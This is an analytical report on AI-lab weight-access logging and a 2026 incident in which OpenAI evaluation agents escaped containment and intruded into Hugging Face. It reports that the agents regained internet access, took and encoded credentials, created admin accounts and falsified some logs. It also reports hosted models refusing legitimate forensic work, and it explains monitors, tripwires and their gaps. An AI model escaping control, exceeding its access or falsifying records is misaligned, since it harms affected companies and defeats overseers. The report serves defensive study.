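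Detailed logs also give managers a record of who opened which file and when. Managers could use this record to track working hours, or to find out which employee spoke to a regulator or journalist. A lab can limit such uses by allowing searches only for security investigations and logging each search. Employees who trust those limits have less reason to evade the logging, for instance by keeping copies of checkpoints on untracked machines.

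### What an archive tells an intruder

An intruder who can read the archive may learn a lot about the lab without touching the weights. For example, a rival who saw 31,250 reads of 64 megabytes each could calculate that the files total 2 terabytes and guess that the model has about a trillion parameters. The log also records the number of machines, the length of each run and the frequency of restarts, which labs often treat as trade secrets.

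The records can also help with the theft, because an intruder who knows which jobs normally read checkpoints, and when, could make a download look like one of them. The joint guidance describes how Volt Typhoon, a group that targets critical infrastructure, searched its victims' Windows security logs for successful logins and used them to identify accounts. The guidance doesn't assess how much this helped the group. It recommends giving people access only to the logs they need for their work.

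Keeping logs longer makes the problem worse, since a three-year log describes all the research done in that time. This is a reason to restrict access to old records rather than delete them. The lab could let its security team search the most recent year directly and require a second person's approval for anything older. It could also give checkpoints neutral names and record what each name refers to in the register of copies. A stolen log would then show that someone read "c-48213" without identifying it as the lab's newest model, although the file's size might still reveal that.

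## Do complete logs lead to detection?

A lab could log every read of its weights and still take months to discover a theft, because someone has to notice the relevant records and act on them. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's security tools had raised an alert two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face's tools produced signals during the intrusion, but neither company connected the evidence in time to keep the models out.

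### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI's technical report describes three alerts. The first was for port sweeps, in which a program contacts many numbered entry points on a network to see which services respond.

| Date | Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Port sweeps in the research environment | An evaluation whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal package server | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
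| July 5 | Outage of the package server | Signs that someone had an administrator's control of the server | Took the server offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual identity-related API calls | Agents gaining control of OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the evaluations, investigated, and linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 |

Better logs probably wouldn't have changed the decision on June 27, because the responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so a port sweep may have looked like normal behaviour. The State Department's alert in 2023 was ambiguous too, but its team contacted Microsoft the same day.

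July 5 was the best chance to prevent the intrusion, because responders had evidence of a serious compromise. They fixed the server, but the agents regained internet access on July 8, a day after evaluations resumed. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it didn't yet understand what the agents' messages and internet access meant for containment. An internal team had noticed both in late May. The June 27 responders also knew about the messages, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not.

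OpenAI published its technical report and this blog post on August 26. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have". I think "should have" fits the evidence better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also took the harsher view, reporting that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

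OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, although its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. The July 19 alert concerned later activity in OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the intrusion.

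Comparing evidence revealed the link. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

All three alerts and most of the intrusion occurred on a weekend. OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing, but a lab should check who would read an alert on a Sunday and whether that person could stop a run.

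This case is an imperfect test of what complete logs can do. OpenAI has promised to improve its collection of security logs, which suggests that there were gaps. But it clearly had a lot of evidence, because it could later date many events to the minute, some as far back as April 20. Alarms for missing logs wouldn't have solved the main problem, because the alerts arrived and people read them.

### Weak signals at Hugging Face

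Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses language models to sort the records from its security tools by urgency and discard the noise. It noticed the compromise from several signals taken together.

Hugging Face's later technical timeline was more critical. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals, but the alerts' severity didn't rise as it should have, and the signals weren't combined into one picture of the attack while it was running. Both accounts may be right if the system connected the signals late. Agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, and their last recorded action was on the afternoon of July 13, after the security team had cut off network access.

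The number of actions made the signals harder to interpret. Investigators later counted 7,677 actions on July 11 alone, more than five a minute. Thousands of failed attempts surrounded the successful ones, whereas most incident reports describe a sequence of steps that worked. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face explaining that defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new approaches.

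A calculation shows why connecting signals matters. Suppose one machine in 10,000 is compromised on a given day, and a certain warning is ten times as likely on a compromised machine as on a normal one.

- After one warning, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against an intrusion.
- After three independent warnings about the same machine, they are about 10 to 1 against.
- After four, they are roughly even.

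An analyst who assesses each warning separately could reasonably dismiss all four. The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, but they often aren't, because one faulty software update can set off several at once. It also requires the tools to use the same identifier for the machine.

The agents had encoded much of the data they took, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A company that relied on the plain search would have replaced only a quarter of its exposed credentials and left the others working.

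### Logs from the agents' own machine

Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it did this. The agents had taken over an outside machine and used it as a base. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. Investigators matched those logs to specific commands, and then to Hugging Face's own records from its data-processing machines, API and containers.

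Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have supplied the whole history. About 4,900 of the actions, or 28%, happened on July 9 and 10, before the agents had obtained anything from Hugging Face's servers, and many of those involved other companies' systems. The outside logs also recorded what the agents tried and in what order, which is difficult to infer from the traces that successful requests leave on a victim's platform.

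Most victims shouldn't expect to be this lucky. An intruder can erase a base machine or rent one in a country where the victim has no legal help. Hugging Face described part of the campaign as running on a swarm of short-lived machines, and any logs stored only on such a machine may disappear with it. Entering someone else's machine to collect evidence can also be illegal, so a victim may have to ask the hosting company to preserve the logs and hope it acts quickly.

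A victim with only its own logs could still learn a good deal. Hugging Face used network flow records to rule out bulk copying from one of its internal databases, without needing the agents' logs. But the victim would be less certain about which secrets an intruder had seen, and would have to replace every credential that a compromised machine could read. It would need its own record of the commands that ran in its containers, copied off each machine immediately. It should also keep the full text of suspicious requests for a while, because investigators can't decode data that a logging tool has discarded.

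On July 16, Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events but still didn't know which model had powered the agents. It found out because OpenAI was investigating its own systems and came forward, which a thief with a stolen model would have no reason to do. The Record considered it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI might not have linked the two incidents without that analysis, but its July 19 alert came from its own monitoring.

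### Using AI to read the logs

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the 17,600 actions because reading them all by hand wasn't practical. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, but they refused because the task required sending them many real attack commands. The company didn't name the models in its disclosure, but Tom's Hardware identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company.

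The refusals have a reasonable explanation, since an attacker and someone investigating the attack may send a hosted model the same text. Hugging Face wrote that it wasn't arguing against safety measures. Model providers could vet security teams in advance, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the incident by adding it to a trusted access programme (OpenAI, 2026). The logs would still have to leave the company. A lab's logs of access to its weights contain many of its secrets, so running a model in-house is better, provided that the lab has first tested it on old incidents.

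A frontier lab has powerful models of its own and can presumably stop them from refusing. It is harder to know whether to trust their conclusions, particularly if one of those models is under investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had this problem in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, to read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

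According to Redwood Research's version of the report, the model made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. The researchers found no specific case where the model lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. Its analysis was difficult to check because it ran to well over a thousand pages. They also concluded that they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

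A lab can reduce these risks without giving up the speed. It can require the model to cite the original record for each important claim, and have a person check that record. For the conclusions that matter most, it can repeat the analysis with a model from another developer, which is less likely to make the same mistakes or to protect the first model. It can also measure how much the analysis misses by adding known suspicious events to a copy of the log. If the model finds only 15 of 20 added events, investigators should assume that it is missing a substantial share of the real ones too.

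The records may also contain false entries. In the cases OpenAI observed, models' attempts to alter their own records did not affect the copies that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out that agents had successfully edited some logs. Both findings could be correct, because a monitor can receive an exact copy of an entry that was false from the start. Comparing transcripts with records that the agents can't write, such as network flows, would help reveal false entries.

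### From an alert to a decision

OpenAI plans remedies that address both the evidence and the response, including a common monitoring baseline for identity, networks and cloud settings, and new host sensors.

Labs can also add tripwires, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. OpenAI doesn't describe its tripwires, but a lab could, for instance, put a fake checkpoint in its storage and raise an alarm whenever someone reads it. Tripwires largely avoid the problem of weak signals, because one read is enough to justify an investigation. The lab has to log data events for the bucket and exclude backup jobs and other programs that read everything from the alarm. A decoy won't catch an intruder who already knows which file to take.

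OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It already had such monitors but wasn't running them on the evaluations in the incident. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

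That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. OpenAI improved its monitoring using the kinds of behaviour it had found in this incident, and the next incident may involve different ones. An earlier alert also wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome, since the June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion and didn't prevent it. These monitors can't detect a person using stolen credentials, or an outsider's AI agent, because neither produces a chain of thought that the lab can read.

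The new rules for responders may therefore matter more than the monitors. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule might not have stopped the June run. The alert came from a general security tool, not a chain-of-thought monitor, and OpenAI is still working out which signals count as severe. The rule will also interrupt legitimate research. A lab that pauses expensive runs for many false alarms will be under pressure to raise the threshold, so it should record how often each kind of alert turns out to be real.

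The July 19 alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, which a faster response could have prevented. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the evidence that responders need, although OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did so.

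An hour is still too long to stop a theft of weights, because an intruder with a fast connection could copy most models in half that time. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to stop a run automatically. It is also building tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given kind, which might shorten searches like the one that took until July 29 to find a remaining checkpoint.

Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This inexpensive change would help many companies, but it works only if the system rates the signal as severe, which Hugging Face's detection had failed to do.

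### Legal demands to preserve the evidence

*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on August 3 that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning him to preserve records of the incident. The demand covers far more than conventional audit logs. According to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), it includes notes that an agent left itself about escaping its controls.

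A demand like this can't bring back records that have already expired. The letter became public 37 days after the June 27 alert, so a company that kept security logs for 30 days would have deleted that day's records. The earliest related activity that OpenAI found, on April 20, was 105 days old by then, so a 90-day history would no longer include it. A lab should suspend routine deletion when it opens a serious investigation, without waiting for a letter from a lawyer or a regulator.

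Containing an incident can also destroy evidence. On July 5, OpenAI preserved the package server's storage before rebuilding the server, and the rebuilt server no longer held the agents' messages. Later that month, OpenAI reinstalled compromised machines and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. These steps were sensible, but responders should copy a machine's disk, and its memory if possible, before wiping it. The credentials that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face came from files that responders had preserved, so deleting those files quickly might have delayed the discovery.

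Preserving everything also creates work and risk. The evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Their records may contain working credentials and personal data, so the preserved copies need the same care as the main archive. The lab also has to preserve data from systems outside that archive, such as chat messages between responders, which may be the only record of why they let a run continue.

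State investigators have since gone beyond asking OpenAI to keep its records. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who had joined the preservation demand, subpoenaed the company to examine whether its safety controls and oversight broke consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened its own investigation in September and had served an investigative subpoena by October 2.

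Outside investigators still depend on the lab to find and hand over the right records. Wijk and colleagues needed two further visits to OpenAI, partly because their first datasets were incomplete. They praised the company for supplying more data, but even then the data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. With a less cooperative lab, a regulator could check the log files against hashes held by an outside organization, but couldn't use the hashes to find a transcript or message that the lab had never included in the files.
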